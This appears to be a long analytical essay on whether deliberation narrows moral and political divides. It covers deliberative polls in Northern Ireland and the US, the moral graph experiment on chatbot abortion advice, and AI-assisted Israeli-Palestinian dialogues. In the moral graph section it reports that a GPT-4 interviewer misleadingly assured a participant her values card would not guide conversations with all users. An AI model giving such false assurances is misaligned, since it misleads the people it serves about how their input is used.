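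Parents' views changed most on how to organise schools. They became more willing to form partnerships with neighbouring schools, including those of the other community, but support for mixed classes and integrated schools was already high and hardly moved. Most of the agreement about educating Catholic and Protestant children together therefore existed before the deliberation. Education officials later cited the poll in support of sharing, and it encouraged plans for a shared campus in Omagh. Support for shared campuses had slipped slightly during the day, although a majority still favoured them.

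Parents' views of each other changed more. The share of Catholics who considered Protestants open to reason rose from 33% to 56%, and the share who considered them trustworthy rose from 49% to 58%. Among Protestants, the share who considered Catholics open to reason rose from 37% to 46%, and the share who considered them trustworthy rose from 47% to 62%. Newcastle University reports that the increases were statistically significant in both communities. But only about 40 Protestants completed the second questionnaire, so the rise from 37% to 46% represents about four people.

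Parents' general liking for the other side increased much less than their belief that it was open to reason. Favourable views of Catholics rose from 54% to 59%, and of Protestants from 54% to 55%. The change in belief may be more useful in a dispute over schools, because people have some reason to argue with opponents they think will listen.

The results come from people who chose to spend a Saturday discussing schools with the other community. Three-quarters of them were women. The published figures do not show whether the improvement in trust lasted. O'Flynn, who led the project, accepts in *Deliberative Polling* (O'Flynn) that critics are partly right to say that deliberative polls work only under particular conditions and for limited goals, and points out that they create a public that has never existed.

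### The constitutional question

The Omagh agenda did not include whether Northern Ireland should remain in the United Kingdom or join the Republic of Ireland, the question that most divides it. Parents also did not have to face the starkest choice about schools, because they could support more integrated schools without agreeing to close a Catholic one.

*What Happens When Mini-Publics Are Held in a Deeply Divided Place?* (Pow and Garry, 2023) compared two meetings of ordinary citizens in Belfast. In autumn 2018, 75 people spent two weekends discussing social care for older people. In March 2019, 49 people spent a day discussing Northern Ireland's constitutional status.

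More than nine in ten participants at each event found the discussion respectful and felt able to express their opinions, and those at the constitutional event agreed more strongly with both points. But they were less likely to say that the discussion had changed their views. At the social care event 63% said that it had, while at the constitutional event 55% said that it had not.

This supports the idea that people hold on to their views more tightly when identity is at stake. However, the care assembly lasted about four times as long, so its members had more time to change their minds. Many people have also never considered social care in detail. At the constitutional event, 59% of participants identified as neither unionist nor nationalist, so those with the strongest identities were a minority even there. Participants also discussed what form a united Ireland might take if voters chose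 one, not whether voters should choose it. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how committed unionists and nationalists would deliberate about the border itself.

The results of an online town hall on the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement, were slightly more hopeful. Ohio State University's *Connecting to Parliament* reports that just over 40% of participants felt it had helped them reconsider their views on the agreement. But they may have reconsidered their views without changing them, and it is easier to reconsider how well a settlement works than to give up the constitutional aim it left open.

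### Twenty-one deliberative polls

*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, provides the largest body of evidence on convergence. It combines 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several policy issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated two changes for each case. *Homogenization* means that members' opinions became less spread out:

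homogenization = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

*Polarization* means that the group's average moved further towards the extreme it already leaned to. For a group that began above 0.5:

polarization = average after − average before

The sign is reversed for a group that began below 0.5. A negative result means the group moved towards the middle or past it.

Suppose five people start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and each moves down by 0.2. Everyone has changed their mind, but homogenization is zero because they are as far apart as before. Polarization is −0.2, since the average has moved from 0.6 to 0.4.

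In the actual polls, homogenization averaged 0.013 and occurred in 59.5% of cases, while polarization averaged −0.022 and occurred in 45.4%. Both averages are very small. On a seven-point scale like the one in the Habermas Machine experiments, the spread of opinion in a typical group would have shrunk by less than a tenth of a point.

The discussions did change people's opinions. The average participant moved by 0.203, or about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. But participants moved in different directions, so their groups ended up nearly as divided as they had started.

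Luskin and colleagues do not regard this as a failure. In their view, good deliberation brings people closer to the opinions they would hold if they had considered everything relevant, and those opinions need not be alike. Someone with a vague, neutral view on a new tax may come to oppose it after learning that it would hurt her business, while her neighbour comes to support it after learning that it would pay for his mother's care.

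They also suggest why other methods produce more convergence. Deliberative polls don't ask for consensus, and facilitators discourage shows of hands. If organisers ask a group to agree, as they did in Buenos Aires, some of the agreement will come from the request. The same may be true when an AI mediator gives everyone a common text to approve. But the Habermas Machine experiments measured agreement differently, so the results are not directly comparable.

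These averages do not show whether moral disputes are different. The polls covered subjects from crime and foreign policy to health care, and several were held for American electricity companies, whose customers may have had few moral convictions about power stations. Luskin and colleagues did not separate the issues by how moral or divisive they were, and did not settle what explains the differences between groups and issues. Opinions hardly converged even across this broad range of subjects, so there is little reason to expect more convergence on abortion.

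### America in One Room

In September 2019, Fishkin and others held America in One Room, a deliberative poll in Texas. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. The agenda did not include abortion.

Some party differences narrowed sharply. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Like the Habermas Machine's result on asylum, this is evidence that opinions on morally charged subjects can change, though both results concerned a particular policy rather than a principle about borders.

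Parties can also converge while their members become less united. Republicans went from near agreement on the requirement to a split of roughly 40 to 60, which brought their average closer to the Democrats' but left them more divided. This helps explain how America in One Room could reduce the distance between parties even though small groups in the 21 polls remained almost as divided as before.

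The organisers mainly compared participants by party rather than by moral conviction. As in the Habermas Machine experiments, the people who changed their minds could have been those who had never seen the policy as a matter of right and wrong.

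## Abortion advice from a chatbot: the moral graph experiment

Ireland's assembly had to recommend what abortion law should allow. In 2023 Klingefjord and colleagues asked 500 Americans a narrower question, what ChatGPT should consider when a Christian girl writes that she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. They wanted to collect values from the public and combine them into an alignment target. Nearly nine in ten participants felt well represented, and about as many thought the outcome was fair. But people can agree on how to advise the girl without agreeing on whether abortion is wrong or whether it should be legal, and the method doesn't include either question.

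OpenAI funded the experiment. The sample matched the American population by age, sex and political affiliation, and each participant picked one of three intentionally divisive prompts. Besides the abortion prompt, there was one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework and one from a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. Participants never spoke to one another, so the deliberation was as limited as the Habermas Machine's.

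### From a slogan to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding merely instrumental ones. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts, because it reflects something the person cherishes. The final definition of a value is a set of such criteria that people often use together in one kind of choice.

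Klingefjord and colleagues class "pro-life" and "pro-choice" as rules or ideological commitments rather than values, and they call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one political arrangement over another. They look for a criterion behind such statements. The one behind "pro-choice" might be whether the chatbot can encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and the one behind "follow the word of the religious leader" might be whether it can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

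A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews each participant to find these criteria. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule behind it protects. It can also ask about a past choice, or about what someone the participant admires would pay attention to. It then uses the answers to write a *values card*, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, and 85 cards remained after the researchers merged near-identical ones.

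### Which of two values is wiser

The cards alone could not guide a chatbot when two of them conflicted, so participants also compared cards. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers value B wiser than value A in some context if, after learning to choose by B, they no longer need A. B might clarify what mattered about A, or balance A against something else that matters.

GPT-4 turned each comparison into a short story about someone who moves from one card to the other. In a story about parenting, the narrator had relied on discipline and felt exhausted, then discovered while reading about astronomy that curiosity was a better motive. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most readers agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with the context, for example "when advising someone in distress".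 The cards and the 100 arrows together form the *moral graph*.

To find the winning card for each context, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. With the usual settings, each card's score is

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (the scores it receives along incoming arrows)

where a card with several outgoing arrows splits its score equally among them. Suppose cards X, Y and Z each have one arrow to A, and A has one arrow to D. X, Y and Z score 0.15 each. A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.53, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.60. D wins with a single arrow, although A has three, because it inherits A's support.

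This is deliberate. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging and voting because people's values depend on their circumstances and improve as they learn, and an average would discard information about both. The drawback is that a winner can depend on very few judgments. If 500 people read three stories each, they make 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 arrows.

### One path through the graph

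Klingefjord and colleagues publish the interview that began with the answer on abortion a language model rated most ideological. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder.

When the chatbot asked for a personal story, the participant instead cited the commandment against killing and added that God had never exempted babies from it. When it asked again, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She wrote that she would have had an abortion because she was mainly concerned about herself, but that her faith had since matured and she was no longer pro-choice. When asked further questions, she mentioned her fear at the time, other people's feelings, and reading the Bible for guidance.

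The chatbot used this to write a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the user's beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them, but it does not mention the baby.

She approved the card for Christians only, because helping a Muslim or Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide its conversations with all users. This was misleading, because the researchers were collecting cards for a single model that would serve everyone. She objected once more, then accepted the card "only with fellow Christians" and submitted it.

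Her card joined a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning card is "Faith-anchored personal growth". That card directs ChatGPT to consider the user's personal relationship with her faith and her own conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this path as an example of how the process protects an alignment target from slogans and campaigns, since each step made the value less ideological. But the subject also changed twice along the way. The participant began with a claim about what abortion does to a child, while her card was about loyalty to a religion, whatever that religion teaches. The winning card then gives a large role to individual conscience, which many believers think can be mistaken about killing.

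### What participants thought of the result

Afterward, 89.1% of participants agreed that the process had represented them well. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's comments. One of the studies used the abortion prompt. The moral graph scored higher than Pol.is on every question about legitimacy, but people may prefer 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer to voting on comments, regardless of how their answers are used.

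The finding that 89% thought the outcome fair is harder to interpret because it is described in three ways. The researchers showed participants their own card between two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and asked whether its position was fair. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say the 89% endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) says they agreed that both the process and the output were fair. The first description is the most specific and supports the weakest claim, since someone can think it fair that a card most readers considered wiser ranks above theirs and still prefer their own.

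The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind the method, compares the parties in words in *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier account of the same experiment. Republicans endorsed their cards more strongly than Democrats did, found the process more clarifying and trusted it more. Democrats gained more respect for other participants. The two parties produced slightly different cards, but the institute found many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different cards and both judged a third wiser than their own. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider at that stage, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about their direction.

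These comparisons don't separate religious from secular participants, or people with strong moral convictions on abortion from people with weak ones. The institute also says that the parties agreed on values for the chatbot "despite having different views about abortion itself", so their agreement involved no convergence on abortion.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the process often brings the values of people with relevant experience to the top, without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. On abortion, they used a language model to find 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These produced 20 cards. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the researchers counted more arrows, this card rose towards the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes.

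That is one card on one prompt, which is weak evidence for "often". This kind of experience also doesn't favour one side. The woman who called abortion murder had once expected to have one herself, so she would probably count among the 60.

### Beneath the slogans, or around the dispute

The case for the method is that slogans are poor evidence of what people care about, since people may adopt one because their friends have or because they enjoy sharing a cause. A person who says that the girl should talk to her religious leader may want her to have wise mentors, and many secular people want that too. When the host presses Edelman on pro-life and pro-choice positions in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman replies that some participants start by calling abortion murder and within minutes are telling a very different story about what matters to them. Participants also recognised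 themselves in the result, and how ideological their first answers were did not correlate with how well they thought the resulting values expressed what they cared about.

A person can believe that abortion is murder and still not want a chatbot to say so to a frightened teenager. The interviews can bring out this restraint, which a poll on abortion law would not measure.

But the woman in the published interview gave reasons rather than a slogan. She said that the fetus feels pain, has a soul and is covered by a commandment. These were reasons for a conclusion about what anyone may do, while the chatbot kept asking what she pays attention to when making her own choices. The experiment's definition of a value excludes her conclusion, so the researchers removed the main point of dispute before they measured agreement.

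The same definition would have excluded "abolish slavery", because it aims to replace one social order with another. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat society's rejection of slavery as real moral progress that a good model of values should be able to represent. An interview with an abolitionist might have produced a card about noticing the dignity of each person one meets. Some slaveholders would have approved that card, but their approval would not have brought anyone closer to freedom.

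In the interview, Edelman sharpens the objection by distinguishing values from norms. People feel that everyone has to follow a norm, such as driving on the same side of the road, whereas a value is a way of living about which a person would welcome wiser guidance. By that test, the beliefs that nobody may kill a fetus and that nobody may force a woman to continue a pregnancy are both norms, but the moral graph collects values. *Full-Stack Alignment* discusses separate ways for AI systems to learn and reason about norms, but does not apply them to abortion.

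One of the experiment's own results suggests how little the cards may have to do with abortion in particular. The researchers showed participants a mixture of cards from all three prompts and asked which would be wise to apply to the prompt they had chosen. Participants selected cards written for their own prompt 38.2% of the time and cards written for another prompt 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to capture what divides people over abortion, since a card about a boy's homework seemed to fit as well as any other. (The researchers had selected the cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own, which would have narrowed any difference.)

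### Whether advice about her own choice is neutral

To someone who believes that abortion kills a child, advice that helps the girl reach her own decision heavily favours one side, though it may seem neutral. If a mother asked whether to abandon her newborn, nobody would want a chatbot to help her explore her feelings and affirm whatever she decided. Encouraging a person to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda" assumes that the choice is hers to make, which opponents of abortion deny.

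No other reply would be neutral either. Urging her to keep the baby takes the opposite side, and refusing to answer leaves her with whatever advice she finds next. The best argument for a reply centred on her choice is that a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people has reason not to steer them on a question that divides the public, even if one side is right. Opponents of abortion could accept that argument and prefer such a chatbot to one that might recommend abortion. But they would be accepting a rule for chatbots while still believing that the chatbot will sometimes help a woman do something terrible.

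Some of the agreement may also rest on different expectations of what mentors will do. A pro-life participant can endorse helping the girl consult trusted mentors because he expects a Christian girl's mentors to tell her to keep the baby, while a pro-choice participant can endorse it because she expects them to help the girl think for herself. Another pro-choice participant might object that a mentor such as an older person at church will pressure the girl.

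GPT-4 wrote each story so that the change would look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway readers. In a story leading to "Faith-anchored personal growth", a woman might discover that her conscience matters more than obedience. A good writer could reverse this, with a woman who always trusted her conscience learning from an abortion she regrets that it had reflected what she wanted to believe, and many believers would call that wisdom too.

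Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles some conflicts poorly. When a question is about who wins and who loses, there may be no third value that balances the other two. They expect such conflicts to appear in the graph as cycles, in which people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. The method cannot resolve a cycle, so they suggest separate personalised models or a vote. They found only one small cycle, but this is weak evidence that the participants had no such conflict, because if half of them think B wiser than A and half think the reverse, the researchers draw no arrow and the graph does not show the disagreement. They omitted about 4% of comparisons because of unresolved conflict. The comparisons did not include the sharpest conflict, which is over whether abortion should be legal.

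### Models and later work

Developers would still have to train a chatbot to follow the graph. They would identify the context of a conversation, look up the winning card, and have people or another model score possible replies by how well they follow the card. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger graph.

*Wise AI*, a grant proposal by Klingefjord, promised a dataset, an academic paper and a model trained on synthetic data within four to six months. The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), which its model card describes as a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on artificially generated conversations. A chain of prompts identified what to attend to in each user's situation, so the values in the training data came from a language model's reasoning and not from the 500 Americans' judgments. The model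 marks which consideration inspired each passage of its reply, which is useful for auditing. It has no accompanying paper.

In 2025, Edelman and colleagues returned to the abortion case as an example of "thick" models of value, which have enough structure to distinguish values from passing preferences or slogans. They described such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and left open whether the moral graph would work for larger and more diverse populations. The 2023 sample was entirely American.

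In February 2026, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* praised Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models. It compared the constitution's detailed account of honesty to the lists on values cards, but objected that the constitution has no formal account of what counts as a value, how values relate, or how to revise them. It did not report any model trained on a moral graph.

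So nobody has shown the participants what a chatbot guided by their graph would write to the girl, or how it would reply if she then asked for the nearest clinic. In its first report, the Meaning Alignment Institute predicted that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had real consequences that some people disliked.

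## AI-assisted dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

By the spring of 2024, six months into the Gaza war, even Israelis and Palestinians who worked for peace found it hard to talk to each other. The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 160 peacebuilding organisations, invited them to a series of online dialogues. Between April and July they answered open questions, voted on each other's answers, and produced ten joint statements that at least 84% of voters in every group endorsed.

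*Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the process and suggests it may be the first to use language models to bridge divides during a high-stakes conflict. An earlier version of the method came out of an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. The statements show that some people on both sides of a war can make joint demands. But these people had already chosen to work for peace, and their statements leave out most of what past negotiators failed to settle.

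### One community at a time

The organisers expected too much mistrust for a joint dialogue to succeed straight away, so they began with three single-community rounds. Israeli Jews went first because the first group had to take part without any encouraging news from the other side, and the organisers thought the more powerful group should do this. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza followed, then Palestinian citizens of Israel, who had a separate round because they may not fully identify with either side.

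After each round, a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators discussed the results and wrote the next set of questions. The organisers also told peacebuilders in all three communities what each group had agreed on. The fourth round brought everyone together.

Konya and colleagues estimate that at least 70, 28 and 13 people actively participated in the first three rounds, and about 138 in the joint round. Of these, 109 were Israeli Jews, 17 were Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 12 were Palestinian citizens of Israel. Participants were anonymous, so the total number of different people across all rounds is unknown. ALLMEP's *AI PULSE Phase I summary* (2024) counts more than 140, while Paris Peace Forum's *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025) gives 420.

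### From individual answers to joint statements

Each round used Remesh, an online platform that looks like a group chat. Participants typed a short answer to a question, then read some of the other answers and said whether they agreed with them or which of two they preferred. In the joint round, software translated every answer into Hebrew, Arabic and English as it came in.

Nobody had time to vote on every answer, so the software predicted the missing votes from the ones people had cast. If people who usually voted the same way as Dana agreed with an answer she had not seen, the software predicted she would too. The organisers then picked the answers that seemed to have support in all the groups.

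GPT-4 listed the distinct ideas in these answers and summarized each, keeping the participants' own words where it could. This is a smaller role than the language model has in the Habermas Machine, where it drafts new positions for a group to consider. Native speakers compared the drafts with the original answers, and representatives of each side had to accept them as fair before they could be used. The representatives also reviewed the questions beforehand and the results afterwards.

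Finally, participants rated every remaining statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. The organisers used no AI to count these votes. If the software had predicted support that did not exist, or GPT-4 had distorted an idea, participants could vote the statement down. But they could not restore a statement that the earlier steps had wrongly removed, because they never saw it.

### Agreement in the least enthusiastic group

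*Bridging-based ranking* is a family of methods that favour items with support from people who usually disagree. The simplest version scores a statement by its *max-min agreement*, which is its approval in whichever group likes it least:

max-min agreement = the smallest of *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₖ

where each *a* is the share of one group that agrees with the statement. The following example uses the real group sizes from the joint round, but the statements and votes are invented.

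| Statement | Israeli Jews (109) | Palestinians, West Bank and Gaza (17) | Palestinian citizens of Israel (12) | All 138 | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign force should disarm Hamas | 104 (95%) | 5 (29%) | 5 (42%) | 83% | 29% |
| Both sides should free everyone they hold without trial | 76 (70%) | 13 (76%) | 9 (75%) | 71% | 70% |
| Two states should share Jerusalem as their capital | 60 (55%) | 10 (59%) | 8 (67%) | 57% | 55% |
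| Every child deserves to grow up in safety | 108 (99%) | 17 (100%) | 12 (100%) | 99% | 99% |

If the organisers had ranked statements by the share of all participants who agreed, the statement about Hamas would have come second, because Israeli Jews made up 79% of them. Max-min agreement ranks it last, and it would stay last even if another thousand Israeli Jews joined and all agreed with it.

However, the statement about children ranks first, even though people would have agreed on it without a dialogue. The proposal for Jerusalem ranks third, although it has a majority in every group and would be a historic result. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards bland statements and want future systems to measure how concrete a statement is as well as how many people accept it.

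Max-min agreement can also be too strict. The organisers compared people by age, gender and religiosity as well as by community, so one wrong prediction about one small group could sink a good statement. They therefore drew up a second list with the method behind Community Notes, the system that the social media platform X uses to add context to posts. It fits this model to the votes, counting agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1:

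vote ≈ μ + *i*ₚ + *i*ₛ + *f*ₚ × *f*ₛ

Here μ is the general tendency to agree, *i*ₚ is how readily person *p* agrees, and *f*ₚ and *f*ₛ are the positions of the person and the statement along the main line of division. The remaining term, *i*ₛ, is the support for the statement that these positions don't explain.

Suppose that μ and every *i*ₚ are zero. If everyone on one side votes +1 and everyone on the other votes −1, taking sides explains all the votes and *i*ₛ is 0. If 80% of each side agrees, the average vote on both sides is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, taking sides explains nothing, and *i*ₛ is 0.6. The organisers kept statements that scored well on either method. The second method doesn't correct the bias towards bland statements, since a sentence about the safety of children would also score well on it.

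### Red lines

In the single-community rounds, participants named their *red lines*, actions or words so unacceptable that they might end the dialogue. They listed what they would not accept from the other side and what they would not do themselves. Konya and colleagues then matched the top three red lines that Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza set for each other with the most similar ones that the other side had set for itself.

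| Who drew the line | What they would not accept | Nearest line the other side drew for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews | Harming Israeli citizens | Supporting or justifying violence |
| Israeli Jews | Justifying the October 7 attack | Supporting or justifying violence |
| Israeli Jews | Calling for Israel's destruction | Refusing to recognise the Israeli side |
| Palestinians | Calling for forced displacement | Talking about deporting Palestinians |
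| Palestinians | Denying the other's existence and Palestinians' rights | Depriving Palestinians of human rights |
| Palestinians | Supporting the war on Gaza and calling the army moral | Harming Palestinian civilians |

Hearing that the other side had already ruled out much of what they feared gave people a reason to join the joint round. Konya and colleagues say that the paired red lines are related but not equivalent, as the last pair shows. An Israeli can respect their own red line by sincerely opposing harm to Palestinian civilians, yet cross the Palestinian one by believing that the army is moral and does its best to avoid such harm.

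When the facilitators reviewed the line about October 7 after the first round, there was strong concern that it would also stop people from discussing why the attack had happened. They resolved this by distinguishing *justifying* the attack from *explaining* it. Claiming that the attack was morally right remained off limits, but anyone could describe what caused it. For example, a Palestinian could argue that the blockade of Gaza had helped Hamas find recruits, as long as she did not say that the attack was right. People began to introduce difficult points by saying that they would not justify something but could explain it.

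This let people keep talking without giving up their convictions. An Israeli whose relative had been killed did not have to debate whether the killing was wrong. Just treating such a question as open can offend people, as the hospital administrator's hesitation did.

The distinction between explaining the attack and justifying it has limits. Explanations often assign blame, and a bereaved listener may hear "the occupation led to this" as an excuse. Someone who believes the attack *was* justified can take part only by not saying so. The rule suits people who already condemn the attack or are willing not to argue about it, and agreeing on it with supporters of Hamas would have been much harder. The rule also came from a few people talking to each other, not from the software.

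### What the groups agreed on

In the joint round, participants produced five demands for world leaders and five messages for people in the region. ALLMEP could use the demands directly in its lobbying of foreign governments and the messages directly in its members' campaigns.

| Addressed to | Statement | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|
| World leaders | An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
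| World leaders | Recognise both sides' trauma | 93% |
| World leaders | Create an international fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% |
| World leaders | Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| World leaders | Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 90% |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Residents | Demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | 92% |
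| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 84% |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Residents | Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

A ceasefire and hostage release was the clear priority among the demands to world leaders. A demand earned 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on, and the organisers averaged the three groups' scores with equal weight. The ceasefire and hostage release scored 0.88, and no other demand scored more than 0.33. A lower ranking earned it at most half a point, so the share of people who ranked it first, averaged across the three groups, must have been at least 76% (0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.88).

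Only 71 people voted on all ten statements: 50 Israeli Jews, 14 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 7 Palestinian citizens of Israel. One changed vote would shift the smallest group's result by about 14 percentage points. The number of voters was about half the number of active participants in the joint dialogue, and people who disliked the dialogue may have been the least likely to return to vote.

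Even so, the vote on self-determination is striking. All 21 Palestinians must have agreed, because one dissenter in either of their groups, of 14 and seven, would have brought agreement below the 96% minimum. In the 2007 experiments, recognition of a Jewish right to Israel was one of the concessions that angered Palestinian absolutists when they were offered nothing sacred in return. The 2024 statement recognizes a right for both peoples, which may have made it easier to accept, but it is also vaguer, because it does not say where either people would exercise that right.

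### Borders, Jerusalem and the right of return

None of the ten statements mentions borders, Jerusalem or Palestinian refugees. The demand to end occupation and settlement expansion comes closest to a core dispute. It is a strong demand, and Konya and colleagues avoid the word "occupation" in their own account to stay neutral. But it leaves open which land is occupied and what should happen to the settlers who already live there. One person could take it to mean a withdrawal from the whole West Bank, and another a border that leaves the largest settlements inside Israel.

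The wording also differs slightly between languages, although native speakers checked the translations. In the Arabic version, everyone must *demand* an end to the occupation, while the Hebrew is closer to *call for*. In a peace treaty, the two sides could spend weeks negotiating that difference.

The call for a ceasefire and the release of hostages was more specific and concerned a question that divided governments at the time. It combined two urgent demands, so neither side had to ask only for its own people's safety. But it left open issues that negotiators were arguing about, such as how long a ceasefire should last and who would govern Gaza afterwards.

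Konya and colleagues published only findings from the single-community rounds that had helped the joint one, and joint statements intended for the public. They withheld each group's separate figures, partly because someone could use them to stir up division. This is a sensible precaution during a war, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether participants discussed Jerusalem and failed to agree or never discussed it.

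According to ALLMEP's summary, Jewish Israelis put more emphasis on building relationships and dealing with trauma, while Palestinians emphasised justice, self-determination and ending the occupation. Participants also disagreed about strategy, with 53% wanting to concentrate on pressuring leaders and 42% on building public support first. ALLMEP suggests doing both, which is a reasonable response to the disagreement about strategy. Compromise is harder on relationships and justice, because a Palestinian may see warmer relations without political change as a way of making the occupation more comfortable.

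### How much the result shows

Konya and colleagues call their work a case study in support of a peace process, not academic research. They had no control group and published no comparison of participants' opinions before and after the dialogue. The votes therefore show whether participants endorsed the group statements, not whether their views converged. Most participants may already have wanted a ceasefire and an end to settlement expansion when they arrived.

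The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP) recruited the participants through its member organisations, and its leaders personally invited the heads of some of these groups. Nobody measured the participants' moral conviction, but few people who spend their working lives on cooperation with the other side are likely to regard all compromise as betrayal.

The wider public is very different from the peacebuilders. According to Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2026), 29% of Jewish Israelis supported negotiations with the Palestinian Authority in July 2026. When asked which eventual solution they would accept, 42% of Jewish respondents chose annexation, 26% two states and 5% a single binational state, while 27% did not know.

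Konya and colleagues compare their results with citizens' assemblies, whose recommendations generally get between 60% and 95% support. But an assembly also includes people who reject the whole idea, and it often votes on detailed measures, so 90% support among volunteers for peace is not a better result than 64% support for abortion on request among a cross-section of the Irish public.

The more modest claim that such a process can work at all during a war has better support. Many people in early 2024 doubted that a constructive joint dialogue was possible. Palestinians in particular can face political and social risks for working with Israelis, and an ALLMEP leader said anonymity was critical for them. One participant felt able to speak "without fear of being judged". Others found the pace too fast for them to think, and one wanted people to "see each other's faces".

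AI probably helped mainly by saving time. Konya and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 did in a few hours what can take negotiators months. Live translation also let people write in their own language. Without a comparison, nobody knows whether a few skilled bilingual mediators would have reached the same ten statements, or more specific ones.

### Later rounds

ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*, the project's home page, lists a second dialogue with about 500 Israeli and Palestinian civil society leaders in June 2025. It fed into a meeting in Paris shortly before a planned United Nations conference on a two-state solution. ALLMEP's *Amidst Regional Escalation, Civil Society Took Center Stage in Paris* explains that the organisers combined participants' ideas with more than 80 reports and gave the combined material to eight working groups, so it is hard to tell how much the AI-assisted dialogue influenced the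 outcome.

The resulting appeal, the Paris Peace Forum's *The Paris Call for the Two State Solution* (2025), goes further than the statements of 2024. It calls on governments to recognise a Palestinian state, restore the Palestinian Authority's role in Gaza, prevent armed groups from returning, and give Israel security guarantees. It sets no terms for borders, Jerusalem or refugees. It mentions the Arab Peace Initiative, a 2002 proposal by Arab states that takes a position on all three, but only as a promise of regional peace.

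The appeal seems to have reached diplomats. ALLMEP's *It's Time 2026* (2026) quotes a French consul general who called the appeal the backbone of the New York Declaration, the plan for two states from the UN process. A further meeting in June 2026 produced another call, which PR Newswire's *G7 Leaders Confront Middle East Crisis with Joint Israeli-Palestinian Proposals in Hand* (2026) attributes to 150 civil society leaders. Arab News' *Israeli, Palestinian civil society meet in France as two-state solution dims* (2026) lists a permanent ceasefire, a halt to settlements and the reconstruction of Gaza among the call's eight points.

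ALLMEP has also used the platform to study the general public, but it has questioned Israelis and Palestinians separately and still describes a dialogue between the two publics as an aspiration. In its April 2026 poll, 74% of Israelis supported or would accept a regional agreement that included a Palestinian state, and 81% of Palestinians could accept one. These results may be consistent with the Peace Index, because a person can prefer annexation and still tolerate a Palestinian state as part of a deal that brings regional peace. ALLMEP's poll measures what people might tolerate, which is useful to a negotiator, but a party that opposed the deal could campaign on what people prefer.

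### Dialogues in other conflicts

The United Nations had used Remesh for peacebuilding since 2020. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) describes a consultation in 2020 with hundreds of Yemenis on a ceasefire and the peace process. It also describes a series of consultations in Libya, where participants called for an end to foreign intervention and for unified national institutions. The Finnish peace organisation CMI held similar dialogues in Sudan in 2023. More than 6,500 people contributed to another process in Sudan, called Tagadom, through Pol.is and a second platform, according to the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker*.

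Wählisch and Kufus warn that governments and armed groups could misuse these tools, and that people without internet access are overlooked. They recommend combining AI with human facilitators.

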